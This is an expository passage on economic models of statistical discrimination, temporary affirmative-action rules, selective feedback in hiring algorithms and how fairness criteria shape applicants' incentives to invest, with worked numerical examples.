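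In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2018) model workers who respond to hiring rules and who find it easier or harder to prepare for a job depending on their group's record. They assume the two groups have the same spread of ability, but the same preparation is easier for someone from the group with the better reputation than for an equally able person from the other group, B. A single cut-off for everybody would end the stereotype in Coate and Loury's market, but here it can leave B behind because B's members find the cut-off harder to reach.

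### A rule at entry and none afterwards

Hu and Chen divide the labor market into an entry market, where firms must hire the same share of each group, and a later market without any such rule. Hu (2017), in *Bias and Diversity II*, likens the entry jobs to internships and trainee posts. Workers pass through the model as follows:

1. Each person chooses how much to invest in education. The cost is lower for people with more ability and for members of a group with a better reputation. More investment makes a person more likely to be qualified.
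2. Entry firms see each applicant's investment and group but not whether the applicant is qualified. They set a standard for each group so that both have the same selection rate. Anyone they reject loses the chance of a skilled job for good.
3. Those hired choose between high and low effort. High effort makes success more likely and is cheaper for qualified people. Firms see the result but not the effort.
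4. After a random time, workers move to the later market, where they go from job to job. Firms there look only at a worker's individual reputation, the share of past jobs that went well. Three successes in six jobs give a reputation of 0.5.
5. The share of all the group's members who have succeeded recently becomes the group's reputation, which sets the training costs of the next generation.

Later firms want workers who always make a high effort, but even those workers sometimes fail. The firms therefore set the standard below the success rate that high effort produces and raise it towards that rate as the worker's record grows. If high effort succeeds 90 percent of the time, the formula Hu and Chen use puts the standard just under 70 percent after 10 jobs and just under 81 percent after 100. A worker who makes little effort and succeeds half the time will eventually fall below it. People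 therefore make a high effort whenever the extra chance of success, multiplied by the wage, at least makes up for the effort.

The rule applies at entry because rejection there is final. A rule in the later market would come too late for the able members of B whom the entry firms had already rejected. Hu and Chen also consider software, which can process a full job history that might overwhelm a human recruiter.

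### Why the groups converge under the rule

By Theorem 3.1, the market has exactly one stable steady state under the rule. Both groups have the same reputation in that state, and the market reaches it from any starting point.

First, investing in qualifications is easier for abler people, so those who meet each group's standard are its ablest members. If firms must hire half of each group, they hire the ablest half, and since the groups have the same spread of ability, the hires from B are as able as the hires from W. The only difference is that fewer of the hires from B are qualified, because investing is harder for B's members and firms must accept less preparation from them to hire half the group.

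Suppose 80 percent of qualified hires and 30 percent of unqualified ones find high effort worthwhile. Anyone who makes a high effort succeeds 90 percent of the time. With low effort, qualified people succeed 50 percent of the time and unqualified people 20 percent. Overall, 82 percent of qualified hires and 41 percent of unqualified ones then succeed. If 70 percent of W's hires and 40 percent of B's are qualified, about 70 percent of W's hires and 57 percent of B's succeed. The 30-point gap in qualifications becomes a gap of about 12 points in results. The gap always shrinks at this step because some qualified people fail and some unqualified people succeed.

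The second step goes from results back to qualifications. Firms hire the same share of each group, so the gap in group reputation comes only from a 12-point gap in results among the hires. If that reputation gap leads to a gap of no more than 12 points in the next generation's qualifications, the gap in results falls to 5 points, then 2, and eventually disappears. The two groups then have the same costs, and firms would choose the same standard for both even without the rule.

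Convergence depends on the assumption that the link from results to qualifications doesn't widen the gap. Hu and Chen state this in their proof but don't derive it from the rest of the model. Equal selection rates make reputation proportional to results, but they don't limit how strongly training costs respond to reputation. Suppose that 40 percent of a group's hires are qualified whenever fewer than 60 percent of its previous hires succeeded, and 70 percent are qualified once more than 65 percent succeeded. The response might be this sharp if a good local school needs a minimum number of families who can pay for it. B then stays at a success rate of 57 percent and W at 70 percent, even with equal selection rates. Both groups could also end up at the lower level.

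The theorem therefore holds if reputation has a mild enough effect on preparation. In this example, each extra point of success must add less than about 2.4 points to the qualified share. Kim and Loury's trap arises when preparation responds much more sharply than this around the dividing line, so the two results don't conflict. An earlier version of the argument, in Hu and Chen (2017), didn't need the second step. *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* assumes that the same share of each group's hires is qualified, so results are equal as soon as the rule begins, and reputations become equal after a delay.

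### The assumptions behind the result

The case for a temporary rule depends on the two groups having equal ability. Otherwise, the ablest half of one group would differ from the ablest half of the other. Results could then differ permanently, and firms would return to unequal selection when the rule ended. Hu and Chen assume equal ability and attribute all differences in preparation to social conditions.

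Firms must also be free to set a separate standard for each group. With a common standard, fewer members of B are hired, and those who aren't hired can't add successes to the group's record, so B's reputation stays lower even if its hires do as well as W's. Hu acknowledges that the proposal resembles a quota, and says that many existing affirmative-action policies arguably work like informal quotas that the law doesn't strictly allow.

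Workers in the model compare the cost of investing with what skilled work pays today, and don't foresee changes in wages. This removes the problem in Kim and Loury's market, where newcomers hold back because better treatment is too far in the future. But it also means people keep investing even as a growing supply of skilled workers is about to lower their pay. If they foresaw the drop, fewer would invest, and expectations might again affect where the market ends up.

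Even when all these assumptions hold, a market that converges to equality under the rule can become unstable after the rule ends. Suppose the groups have become equal, firms have returned to a single standard, and B's reputation then falls by chance to one point below W's. If many people have abilities close to the cut-off, the slight rise in B's costs might open a three-point gap between the shares of the two groups who get entry jobs. If about 40 percent of the people near the cut-off succeed once hired, the gap in reputation widens to 1.2 points in the next generation and keeps growing.

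Chance alone can produce the first gap between groups. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025) model a college that takes the best-qualified candidates from two identical groups and treats equally qualified people alike. College makes the next generation more likely to be qualified. Random differences between the groups appear, fade and reappear, and they can be larger when the groups are smaller. They fade more slowly if college makes more difference to people's prospects.

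Pokharel and colleagues then give members of whichever group is ahead a very slight extra advantage, such as better contacts, which can make an accidental lead permanent. In such a market, reaching equality once is not enough, and another temporary rule would be needed whenever a gap reopened. Hu and Chen also link reputation to costs in a way that favours the group that is ahead, but they assume the link is weak enough for their temporary rule to overcome.

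### Why the patronizing outcome does not arise

Firms lower B's standard in this model too, but this doesn't discourage training as it does in a patronizing equilibrium, because firms in the entry market see investment itself rather than a test result that an untrained worker might get past. An applicant who invests less than the standard gets nothing. More people can meet a lower standard, and as long as firms must hire half of B, half of B invests enough to get in.

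The favourable treatment also ends at entry. Hires from B must do well in the job to get another skilled job, so they have the same reason to make an effort as equally able and qualified hires from W.

A milder form of the problem remains. Able members of B who would have met a higher common standard now prepare only enough to meet the lower one, because extra preparation doesn't help them get hired. B's hires are then less well prepared on average than the smaller number who would have been hired under a common standard. The group gains only if giving more people a chance to succeed makes up for this.

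The full problem could return if unprepared applicants could pass by luck or by polishing a CV, because a lower standard would then again reduce the value of real preparation. This is a serious possibility when screening software receives only a list of courses and former employers. Extending the rule to the later market would also do harm if firms had to keep hiring members of B with poor records to meet it, because members of B would then gain less from effort.

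The later market might also be less fair than Hu and Chen assume. Jehiel and Leduc (2024) model employers who know that a worker may have benefited from affirmative action but can't tell whether they did. These employers therefore give less weight to the credentials of everyone in the targeted group, including people who would have succeeded without help. This never happens in Hu and Chen's later market, because firms there look at a worker's record without regard to group.

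*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) estimates how a lasting bias would affect drivers on an online platform. In the baseline model, minority drivers are underrated at first, and reviews gradually correct this. In a simulation where the bias never goes away, their perceived quality settles 1.47 grades below their true quality. A good record is then worth less, so new minority drivers put in 5.4 percent less effort, and joining the platform is worth 6.1 percent less to them. These effects are modest, but they would work against a rule limited to entry, because members of B have less reason to succeed if later employers keep discounting their successes.

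### Who gains and who loses

Under Theorem 3.2, the equal steady state is better for some people and worse for nobody than the unequal ones that can arise when firms use a common standard or discriminate statistically. This holds if demand for skilled workers is unsaturated, meaning that firms would hire more of them at the current wage, which is already at its maximum. Additional skilled workers therefore don't lower anyone's pay.

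Suppose the groups are the same size. Under a common standard, the ablest 65 percent of W and the ablest 35 percent of B get entry jobs. Under the rule, the ablest 50 percent of each group do. Only qualified people from the ablest 40 percent of each group last in the later market, because for the others the extra earnings don't justify high effort. The rule therefore opens a skilled career to qualified members of B who rank below the top 35 percent of their group but within the top 40. Firms also gain, because they wanted to hire such people. Members of W who rank between the top 50 and the top 65 percent lose their entry jobs, but they would not have lasted in the later market.

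The example depends on the later standard lying between the two entry standards for B. If only the most able 30 percent could stay in the later market, every member of B who met that standard would already have entered under the common standard, so wider entry alone would not give anyone a lasting skilled job.

The claim that nobody loses is also based only on jobs in the later market. The 15 percent of W who no longer get an entry job lose its higher wage, which for some of them was worth more than the cost of preparing. W's reputation may also fall because fewer of its members get a chance to succeed, and its next generation would then pay more for training. Hu and Chen leave both losses out of the comparison. The theorem shows only that firms can fill skilled jobs better without pushing out W's established workers.

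When demand is saturated, established workers lose too, because an increase in skilled workers lowers the wage for all of them. Suppose the wage falls from 1 to 0.9. High effort raises a qualified worker's chance of success from 50 to 90 percent, so the value of that effort falls from 0.40 to 0.36. A worker whose cost of effort is 0.38 stops making the effort, builds a worse record and eventually loses the skilled job. Those who stay earn 10 percent less. These losses fall on established workers in both groups, though more of them are in W. Newly hired members of B gain, as do firms, which pay less for skilled work. The 2017 version claimed that the equal state was better for some and worse for none under "weak conditions", but the 2018 theorem instead requires unsaturated demand.

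The theorem compares only final states. Hu accepts that there are "surely losses of various kinds" during the transition, including less productive hiring, and that the entry firms bear the whole burden of the rule. The model does not estimate how long convergence takes. Hu also leaves open whether a softer target than full parity would work, and whether subsidies for education could replace the rule.

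Governments may also fail to end a rule that is no longer needed. In Jehiel and Leduc's model, a series of policy makers, all of whom want what is best for society, each decide whether to continue affirmative action. A temporary policy would be best, because the sense of injustice among workers whose credentials employers discount eventually outweighs the benefit to later generations. Yet in equilibrium every policy maker continues the policy.

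## Screening systems that learn only from the people they select

In the models so far, a group falls behind because its members respond to how employers treat them or inherit the effects of how employers treated their parents. But a gap can last even if applicants never change their behavior, because an employer finds out how well someone does a job only by hiring that person. Because of this selective feedback, applicants from a group that the employer rarely hires from stay hard to judge, which makes them unlikely to get selective jobs.

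### What a firm's own records leave out

A firm that checks its records for unfairness may miss it, because it knows the outcomes only of the people it hired. In the earlier example with twelve applicants from each group, the firm's single cut-off accepted three quarters of the qualified applicants from group A but only half of those from group B. If the firm looks only at the people it hired, the acceptance rate for qualified applicants is 100% in both groups, so the measured gap is zero. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap in this rate is always zero when a firm computes it from accepted people alone, whatever the true gap.

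The firm could instead predict how the rejected applicants would have done, but errors in those predictions most affect the group it rejects most often. Suppose it rejects 90 percent of B and 50 percent of A, and it underestimates the share of qualified people among the rejected by 10 percentage points in both groups. Its estimate of the qualified share among all applicants is then 9 points too low for B and 5 points too low for A, so the same error makes B look 4 points worse relative to A. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that accepts some people partly to improve the prediction.

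### When recent hires make a group easier to judge

Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, add such a loop to Phelps's model. In each round, a firm meets a new pool of applicants from a group, whose skill follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It estimates each person's skill as Phelps's employer does and hires everyone whose estimate is above a fixed bar. Phelps took the size of the test error as given, but here it depends on how many people from the group the firm hired in the previous round:

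noise variance = 1 ÷ (group size × last round's hiring rate)^b

where b sets how strongly hiring reduces the noise. Baek and Makhdoumi give two reasons for this link. The firm learns from the performance of the people it hires, and those people later help to judge applicants with a similar background. Graduates of a college, for instance, know what a good grade there looks like. Only the last round counts because employees leave and the skills a firm needs change.

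The firm knows how noisy its information is and correctly believes that both groups have the same average skill. Noise still lowers the hiring rate, as it did with a cut-off in Phelps's model, because the estimates bunch around the average and few reach a bar above it:

hiring rate = 1 − Φ(bar × √(1 + noise variance))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The argument holds only if the bar is above the average. If the bar were below it, noise would lead the firm to hire more people, so the model fits selective jobs and not those that most applicants get.

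For a numerical example, set the bar at 1, the group size at 20 and b at 1. If the firm hired a share h of the group last time, the next rate is

1 − Φ(√(1 + 0.05/h))

With perfect information, the firm would hire 15.9 percent of the group. The table follows two groups with the same skills but different starting rates.

| Starting rate | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | Eventually |
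|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72% | 0.24% | 0.0001% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 8.1% | 10.2% | 11.1% | 11.6% |

If the hiring rate is above about 1.24 percent, where the noise variance is 4.04, each round's hires make the next applicants easier to judge, until the rate settles at 11.6 percent. At lower rates, there are too few hires to keep the noise from growing, and the rate falls toward zero. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that a group has at most one stable steady state with a positive hiring rate, and that zero is always stable too. If the hiring bar is too high for the group's size, zero is the only stable steady state.

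No one in this market holds a wrong belief about average skill, and no applicant has made any choice. When Baek and Makhdoumi let applicants raise their skill through visible effort, such as earning a certificate, the same two outcomes remain, provided the effort is burdensome enough. As a group's hiring rate falls towards zero, its members' effort does too. The groups then differ in skill, but the hiring gap came before the skill gap.

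### Smaller groups and fewer places

A smaller group supplies fewer hires at the same hiring rate, so the firm learns less about it. If the group in the example were 12 instead of 20, its hiring rate would have to start above 4.2 percent to avoid falling to zero, and would then settle at 6.7 percent. If the group were 10, its hiring rate would fall to zero from any starting point. This market would therefore not produce equal hiring rates by itself, even with equal skill and no prejudice.

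So far the firm hires everyone above the bar, and neither group affects the other. Baek and Makhdoumi also study a firm with a fixed number of places, which it gives to the applicants with the highest estimates. The groups then compete for places, and if places are scarce enough, the smaller group disappears from the firm even when both start with the same hiring rate. Both groups remain if places are plentiful and they start with similar hiring rates, though the smaller group has the lower rate.

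When more people apply for the same number of places, the group the firm knows better also gets a larger share of them. Suppose two groups are the same size, with a noise variance of 0.43 for one and 2.5 for the other. With the bar at 1, the better-known group gets 79 percent of the places. If the number of applicants doubles, the firm has to raise the bar to about 1.27, and that group's share rises to 88 percent. Estimates for the other group lie closer to the average, so the higher bar excludes a larger proportion of its members who would have passed before. An employer that suddenly receives far more applications could see this shift without changing its software.

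### A simulated hiring system

The formula for the noise is an assumption, so Baek and Makhdoumi also simulated a firm that trains a predictor on its own hires. The firm starts with records of between 50 and 2,000 randomly chosen people. In each round, 5,000 people from one group apply, each with ten recorded traits that partly determine skill. The firm scores them, hires everyone above a fixed score, observes how the hires perform and retrains the predictor on those hires alone. Baek and Makhdoumi ran each setting for 100 rounds and repeated it 300 times.

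When the hiring bar was set so that 30 percent of applicants would pass if the firm could predict perfectly, every run ended with a hiring rate of either zero or between 20.0 and 25.1 percent. Starting with more records made a rate of zero less likely, but small groups ended at zero even when the firm started with 2,000 records.

The collapse to zero depends on a common technique called regularization, which pulls predictions towards a default value when data are scarce. Here the default is average skill, which is below the bar, so a firm with few records scores nearly everyone too low to hire. The simulation also has only one group. A predictor trained on several groups could use what it learned about one to judge another. This might prevent the collapse, or it might mislead the firm if the same trait relates to skill differently in different groups.

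### Learners that keep all their data

Most models of selective feedback in hiring assume that data stay useful forever. They treat hiring as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it, and so must choose between the machine with the best record and one that might be better. A greedy learner always chooses the machine with the best record. If it plays two machines once each and only the worse one pays out, it may never try the better one again. Language models given hiring decisions can also explore too little.

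Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when a greedy learner can get stuck for good. This can happen if there is a "decoy", a false account of the machines in which an inferior one is the best and pays exactly what it pays in reality. Playing that machine will never produce evidence against the false account. This resembles Arrow's self-confirming beliefs, except that the belief can last without anyone responding to it. The chance of getting stuck may be very small, however. An employer also sees different candidates each time, and Slivkins, Xu and Zuo show that a greedy learner can succeed if cases vary enough and a simple enough formula links their traits to results.

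Junpei Komiyama and Shunya Noda apply the idea to hiring in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*. In their model, firms take turns hiring one worker each and share the records of all past hires. Traits such as grades or references relate to skill in the same way in both groups, but firms estimate the relation separately for each group in case a reference means different things in different groups. If the first few minority hires do badly by chance, firms underestimate the minority. If they then stop hiring from it, they never discover their mistake.

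Whether firms stop hiring from a minority they underestimate depends on the mix of candidates. With one candidate from each group per vacancy, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that the minority candidate gets the job despite the underestimate. Each such hire improves the estimate, and the average loss per hire from choosing the wrong person shrinks towards zero. But if a single minority candidate competes with many majority candidates, at least one of them nearly always looks better. In the theorem, for a market that makes 1,000 hires, about ten majority candidates per vacancy are enough to create a substantial chance that firms never hire from the minority again after an initial sampling phase.

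A similar trap can occur on an online platform that rates everyone in the same way. Onuchic describes a model by Che, Kim and Zhong in which buyers rarely try sellers from one group. The platform gathers little information about those sellers, so even a good rating is less informative about them, and buyers have a reason to keep avoiding them.

Komiyama and Noda propose an exploration bonus based on the "upper confidence bound", the highest skill that the data make plausible for a candidate. Suppose a firm estimates a minority candidate's skill at 60, give or take 12, and a majority candidate's at 65, give or take 2. If the government pays the firm a subsidy equal to the margin of error for the candidate it hires, the candidates are worth 72 and 67 to the firm, so it hires the minority candidate. The margin and the subsidy shrink as data accumulate.

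The subsidies never quite reach zero, so the pair also designed a version in which a group's subsidy stops once the margin is small compared with the variety among candidates. After that, strong minority candidates will sometimes come out ahead without help, and their results supply the remaining data. The total cost of this version hardly grows with the number of hires, while the cost of the permanent subsidy grows roughly with the square root of that number. Bardhi and colleagues, whose model is described next, mention an exploration-based screening algorithm by Li, Raymond and Bergman that selected better and more diverse workers.

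The Rooney Rule, which began in American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate, can also work. In the model, the interview reveals something new about a candidate, so someone undervalued on the basis of the records can still get the job. The rule works best if interviews are informative. If it stays in force, it keeps out majority candidates who would have been better finalists. In simulations of 1,000 hires, dropping the rule after the first 100 gave a smaller loss and fairer hiring.

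These temporary measures have lasting effects because firms keep what they learn about the *group*. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026), in *Early-Career Discrimination*, study firms that learn only about individuals. In jobs like the night guard's, which reveal only failures, the second worker gets a chance only after the first has failed. When the two are almost equally promising, the second worker's expected lifetime pay, as a share of the first's, is

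(1 − p) × λ ÷ (λ + r)

where p is the chance that a worker is able, λ is the yearly rate at which an unable worker fails and r is the discount rate. If half of workers are able, unable ones fail after two years on average and the discount rate is 5 percent, the second worker can expect about 45 percent of the first's pay. Even if failures came at once, the figure would be only 50 percent. Flexible wages don't remove the gap, and scarcer jobs widen it.

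Hiding workers' groups from the employer would equalize their prospects with almost no loss, since the two groups are nearly equal to begin with. But in this model, one worker's good record does not help the next worker from the disfavoured group. If the employer could see groups again, it would favour the same group among new workers, so a group-blind rule would have to be permanent.

### When timing matters

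If firms do learn about groups, the value of a temporary rule depends on how long the information lasts. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, it matters greatly whether a firm hires 100 people from a group at once or one person in each of 100 rounds. They point out that in bandit models the firm learns the same thing either way.

The numerical example can show both cases if we keep the formula but, in one version, let the noise depend on all past hires instead of only the last round's. We start with a group from which the firm has hired only 0.2 percent of one round's applicants, then compare two rules that require the same number of hires.

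| Temporary rule | If data last one round | If data never expire |
|---|---|---|
| One round at 11% | 11.4% in the next round, eventually 11.6% | 11.5% in the next round, eventually 15.9% |
| Ten rounds at 1.1% | 0.9% in the next round, eventually 0% | 11.5% in the next round, eventually 15.9% |

When data expire after one round, the firm is no better informed after many rounds at 1.1 percent than after one. When data never expire, both rules leave the firm with the same records and the same later outcomes. If 1.1 percent were only a minimum, the rule would have no effect after one round, because the firm would then choose to hire about 1.4 percent on its own.

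A strong rule is thus better only if data go stale, and even then it only needs to be strong enough to cross the dividing line. One round at 1.3 percent would start a slow recovery that takes three more rounds to pass 2 percent, while one round at 11.6 percent takes the group straight to its lasting rate.

The rule may also have to last longer if old data lose their influence gradually. In another version of Baek and Makhdoumi's model, the new noise is a weighted average of the old noise and the noise implied by the latest hires. The dividing line and the steady states stay the same. Suppose the latest hires get a weight of one tenth and the noise variance starts at 5. One round at 11.6 percent then lowers it only to 4.54, and the group needs three such rounds to get below 4.04. A milder rule that lasts longer can require fewer hires in total, since eleven rounds at 1.4 percent would also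 work with fewer than half as many. At 1.1 percent, however, no number of rounds would be enough.

Designers of learning software often discard old data on purpose. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020) describes methods that handle changing conditions by using only recent observations, giving them more weight or restarting the learner regularly. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) keeps only the latest month and a half of data in simulations modelled on an email campaign. Hiring data probably stay relevant longer than data on email readers, but a firm that trained its screening system only on recent hiring records could lose the lasting benefit of a mild rule.

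### Bonuses, quotas and better tests

If data stay useful indefinitely, a firm can keep using the information it gains from a temporary bonus or quota. When data go stale, the bonus or quota has a lasting effect only if it raises the hiring rate to the point where ordinary hiring replaces the data as fast as they expire.

In the example, the firm can give a group a bonus by adding points to each estimate. For a group with a noise variance of 5, adding 0.1 for one round is enough to start a recovery, but adding 0.04 in every round is not. The longer the firm waits, the larger the bonus must be. A group that had a hiring rate of 1 percent in the last round needs a bonus of at least 0.08. If the firm waits two more rounds, the rate drops to 0.24 percent and the group needs at least 0.52, about half a standard deviation of skill.

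Delay does not raise the hiring rate that a quota has to reach, but a higher quota lowers the average skill of the firm's hires while it lasts. If the firm must hire 11.6 percent of a group with a noise variance of 5, the hires have an average skill of about 0.69, well below the usual bar of 1. With a quota of 1.3 percent, the average would be about 1.05, though some hires would be below the bar.

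A regulator is unlikely to know where the dividing line is, but it may not need to. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that once one group has reached its positive steady state, hiring the same share of the other group for a single round always starts that group's recovery, if it has a positive steady state. They note that US law prohibits explicit quotas, and suggest that firms could aim for equal rates through wider recruitment.

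If no such state exists, equal rates can still look successful for a while. For the group of size 10, zero is the only lasting outcome. If 11.6 percent of that group is hired for one round, the rate falls to 8.6 percent after the rule ends, then to 7.1 and 6.0. It is still 4.3 percent in the fifth round, but below 0.1 percent by the ninth. Researchers who stopped after two or three rounds could easily mistake this slow decline for a partly lasting gain.

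Instead of hiring more people, the firm can reduce the noise with more interviews or a better test. In the example, getting the variance below 4.04 for one round is enough for the group to recover. Information from other groups may also permanently cap the noise variance. With a cap of 3, the firm would always hire at least 2.3 percent of the group, which is above the dividing line, so the group would recover without any rule. With a cap of 5, the hiring rate could stay at 0.7 percent indefinitely.

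## How different fairness rules fare when applicants respond to them

The firms in the previous section could shut out a group even if its members never changed their behavior. Patty and Penn (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* that most research on fair algorithms also takes people's qualifications as given and asks how to sort them fairly. In economic theories of discrimination, people can often decide whether to qualify. If they can, a rule's effect on their incentive to invest in qualifications matters as much as how it sorts them today.

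### What an applicant gains by investing

In Coate and Loury's model, training is worth the reward for the job multiplied by how much it raises the chance of selection. The same reasoning applies to any selection rule. If a job is worth w to an applicant and investing costs C, investing pays if

w × (acceptance rate if qualified − acceptance rate if unqualified) > C

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) applies this condition to software that weighs any number of traits. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) applies it to crime, where the decision is whether to convict someone rather than whether to hire them.

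The expression in brackets, the acceptance gap, is the part of the incentive that a fairness rule can change. The earlier example with twelve applicants from each group gives these gaps:

| Rule | Cut-offs (A, B) | Acceptance gap in A | Acceptance gap in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 60, 60 | 75% − 25% = 50 points | 50% − 12.5% = 37.5 points |
| Equal selection rates | 60, 40 | 75% − 25% = 50 points | 100% − 37.5% = 62.5 points |
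| Equal error rates | 60, 50 | 75% − 25% = 50 points | 75% − 25% = 50 points |

Applicants have more reason to invest in qualifications when there is a larger gap between the acceptance rates of qualified and unqualified applicants. Requiring equal error rates makes both acceptance rates the same across groups, so the gap is the same too. Requiring equal selection rates equalizes only a weighted average of the two rates, so either group can have the larger gap. In the example here, group B has the larger gap and so more reason to invest than group A. In Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, employers also select the same share of each group, but the gap is 75 percentage points for group W and only 25 for group B.

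Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker rule, equality of opportunity, which requires only that employers accept qualified candidates at the same rate in each group. It would not prevent the patronizing equilibrium, because employers in that equilibrium accept every qualified candidate from both groups.

That equilibrium depends on investment being all or nothing. Craig and Fryer cite Altonji and Blank (1999), who found that it disappears if people can choose how much to invest.

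### Equal error rates as the best incentive

Jung and colleagues ask which rule would lead the fewest people to commit crimes. In their model, a court sees a noisy signal of guilt and may treat two groups differently. The groups have different opportunities for legal work, so their crime rates can differ even if they face the same risk of punishment. In each group, crime is lowest when the gap between the conviction rates of the guilty and the innocent is widest. The court maximizes this gap by convicting whenever the signal is at least as common among the guilty as among the innocent. That comparison does not depend on the group's crime rate, so the best rule is the same for both groups and leads to equal error rates.

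A court could instead convict everyone whose probability of guilt was above, say, 90 percent. It would need less evidence to convict someone from the group with the higher crime rate. This rule may be more accurate for a given set of defendants, but individuals can't change their group's crime rate, so using it weakens the link between what they do and what happens to them. The employers in Coate and Loury's model do the same when they set a higher standard for the group they think is less qualified.

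In Coate and Loury's main example, a rule requiring equal error rates would force employers to use one standard for both groups. If W makes up 90 percent of workers, 72.5 percent of all workers are qualified. This is above the dividing line of 52.6 percent, so employers set the common standard at 0.6. The next year, 75 percent of B trains, and the regulator can drop the rule. This works unless B makes up more than about 89 percent of workers, whereas requiring equal selection rates works only if B makes up more than about a fifth.

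Incentives can be equal across groups and still be weak. In the variant where a good assignment is worth only 2 and W makes up 60 percent of workers, 65 percent of all workers are qualified. That is below the dividing line of 71.4 percent, so employers hold everyone to the higher standard, and W's qualified share falls to B's level of 50 percent.

### Where equal error rates fall short

Equal incentives don't lead to equal qualifications if one group has higher training costs. Suppose B's costs in the main example are spread evenly from 0 to 1.5 instead of from 0 to 1. Under a common standard of 0.6, 75 percent of W trains but only 50 percent of B. Employers select 81.25 percent of W and 62.5 percent of B, a ratio of 77 percent, still below four fifths. If the rule ends, B's qualified share is just below the dividing line, so employers raise the standard for B again and the share falls to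 33 percent. The rule would have to stay in force until B's costs came down.

Jung and colleagues' result may also fail to hold if the signal is more informative about one group. Suppose a test passes 90 percent of qualified and 10 percent of unqualified applicants in group A, but 70 and 30 percent in group B. To give A the same error rates as B, an employer would have to reject a quarter of A's applicants who pass and accept a quarter of those who fail. The gap between the acceptance rates of A's qualified and unqualified applicants would shrink from 80 to 40 points, while B would gain nothing and would be helped more by a better test.

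The rule also covers only the people the decision-maker assesses. In an extension of the crime model, police inspect one group more often than the other, and each group's incentive becomes the acceptance gap multiplied by its chance of inspection. The equivalent in hiring is the chance that anyone opens an application. If recruiters open all of A's applications and half of B's, equal error rates among the opened applications leave B with half of A's incentive.

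Jung and colleagues consider equal error rates easy to check, because an investigator doesn't have to identify the borderline cases that a common test for bias depends on. This advantage mostly disappears in hiring, where firms don't see how the people they reject would have performed. Liu and colleagues note that accepting a few people at random would in theory provide the missing data, but consider this a large problem in practice.

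### The dispute over group-blind rules

In Coate and Loury's market, a group-blind rule has the same effect as equal error rates because the test works the same way for both groups. Their only objection to the rule was that a regulator could not enforce it. In Hu and Chen's market, the rule can fail even with perfect enforcement. Jung and colleagues mention a 1977 model by Loury in which differences between groups may also persist after discrimination stops. The two sides disagree more about whether the groups face the same costs than about how incentives work.

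Using the same hiring rule for both groups can fail even if their training costs are equal. Liu and colleagues show this with scores that mean different things in different groups. Suppose that in group A, unqualified members' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 40 and qualified members' scores from 40 to 100. In group B, the ranges are 0 to 80 and 80 to 100, perhaps because its members can afford more coaching for the test. The groups are the same size, an employer loses as much on a bad hire as it gains on a good one, the job is worth 0.6 to an applicant, and training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each group.

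| Cut-off | Share of A who train | Share of B who train |
|---|---|---|
| 40 for everybody | 60% | 30% |
| 80 for everybody | 20% | 60% |
| 40 for A, 80 for B | 60% | 60% |

At a common cut-off of 40, the software classifies everyone in A correctly but accepts half of B's unqualified members, which halves B's incentive to become qualified. At 80, it classifies everyone in B correctly but rejects two thirds of A's qualified members. Both outcomes are stable because the employer is already using the most profitable common cut-off in each. A temporary intervention might therefore only change which group is ahead.

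This can happen even if neither group has an easier test. Liu and colleagues also study software that weighs several traits, where the best weights differ between two otherwise identical groups. If a good hire earns more than a bad one costs, the employer chooses the weights that suit the group with more qualified members, and that group's lead grows. If a bad hire costs more, the employer chooses the weights that suit the group with *fewer* qualified members. That group then invests more and overtakes the other, so the employer switches weights, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

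### Separate rules and subsidies

Separate cut-offs solve the problem in the table, where they also produce equal error rates and equal selection rates. Liu and colleagues prove that if the software can judge each group perfectly with its own rule, separate rules get the most people in every group to invest. But in Coate and Loury's market, where the test makes mistakes, separate rules keep group B behind. A common standard helps B there because W's better record counts in B's favour.

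Liu and colleagues explored this conflict in simulations based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that people invest in their ability to repay a loan, which the data can't confirm, and they warned against reading the results as policy advice. When the costs of that investment were spread evenly, separate rules raised the share of qualified people in the White and Asian groups and lowered it in the Black and Hispanic groups, by less than three percentage points in each case. When the costs clustered around two values, the effect could be much larger, and its direction depended on how many people were qualified at the start.

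The choice of rule therefore depends on why a group is behind. A group whose records the software misreads needs its own rule, but a separate rule can make employers' low expectations permanent if those expectations are what put the group behind.

Liu and colleagues find subsidies for investing more dependable. Lowering a group's cost of investing always creates a steady state with a higher qualified share, even if the software makes mistakes. But the market may not reach that state. In one simulation with separate rules, a large subsidy for the Black group caused its qualified share to cycle and lowered the average. Large subsidies for one group also sometimes reduced investment among the others.

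### How far software logs answer Coate and Loury

A regulator can hardly check what a manager concluded from an interview, but screening software can record each applicant's data, score and cut-off. An auditor with access to the software can resubmit an application with only the applicant's group changed and see whether the score differs. Much of Coate and Loury's objection to group-blind rules therefore does not apply to the automated step.

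The log of an automated screen doesn't cover the rest of the hiring process, such as what a recruiter notices when interviewing the applicants who pass. According to a footnote in Coate and Loury, if the regulator has less detailed information than the employer, enforcing group-blind decisions has effects similar to those of requiring equal selection rates. An incomplete log could therefore bring back the risk of a patronizing outcome.

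An auditor with a complete log still could not tell whether the same record means the same thing in both groups. In the example with cut-offs of 40 and 80, the auditor would find that a common cut-off treats equal scores equally, but would need to know who was qualified to discover that it gives the groups very different incentives to train.

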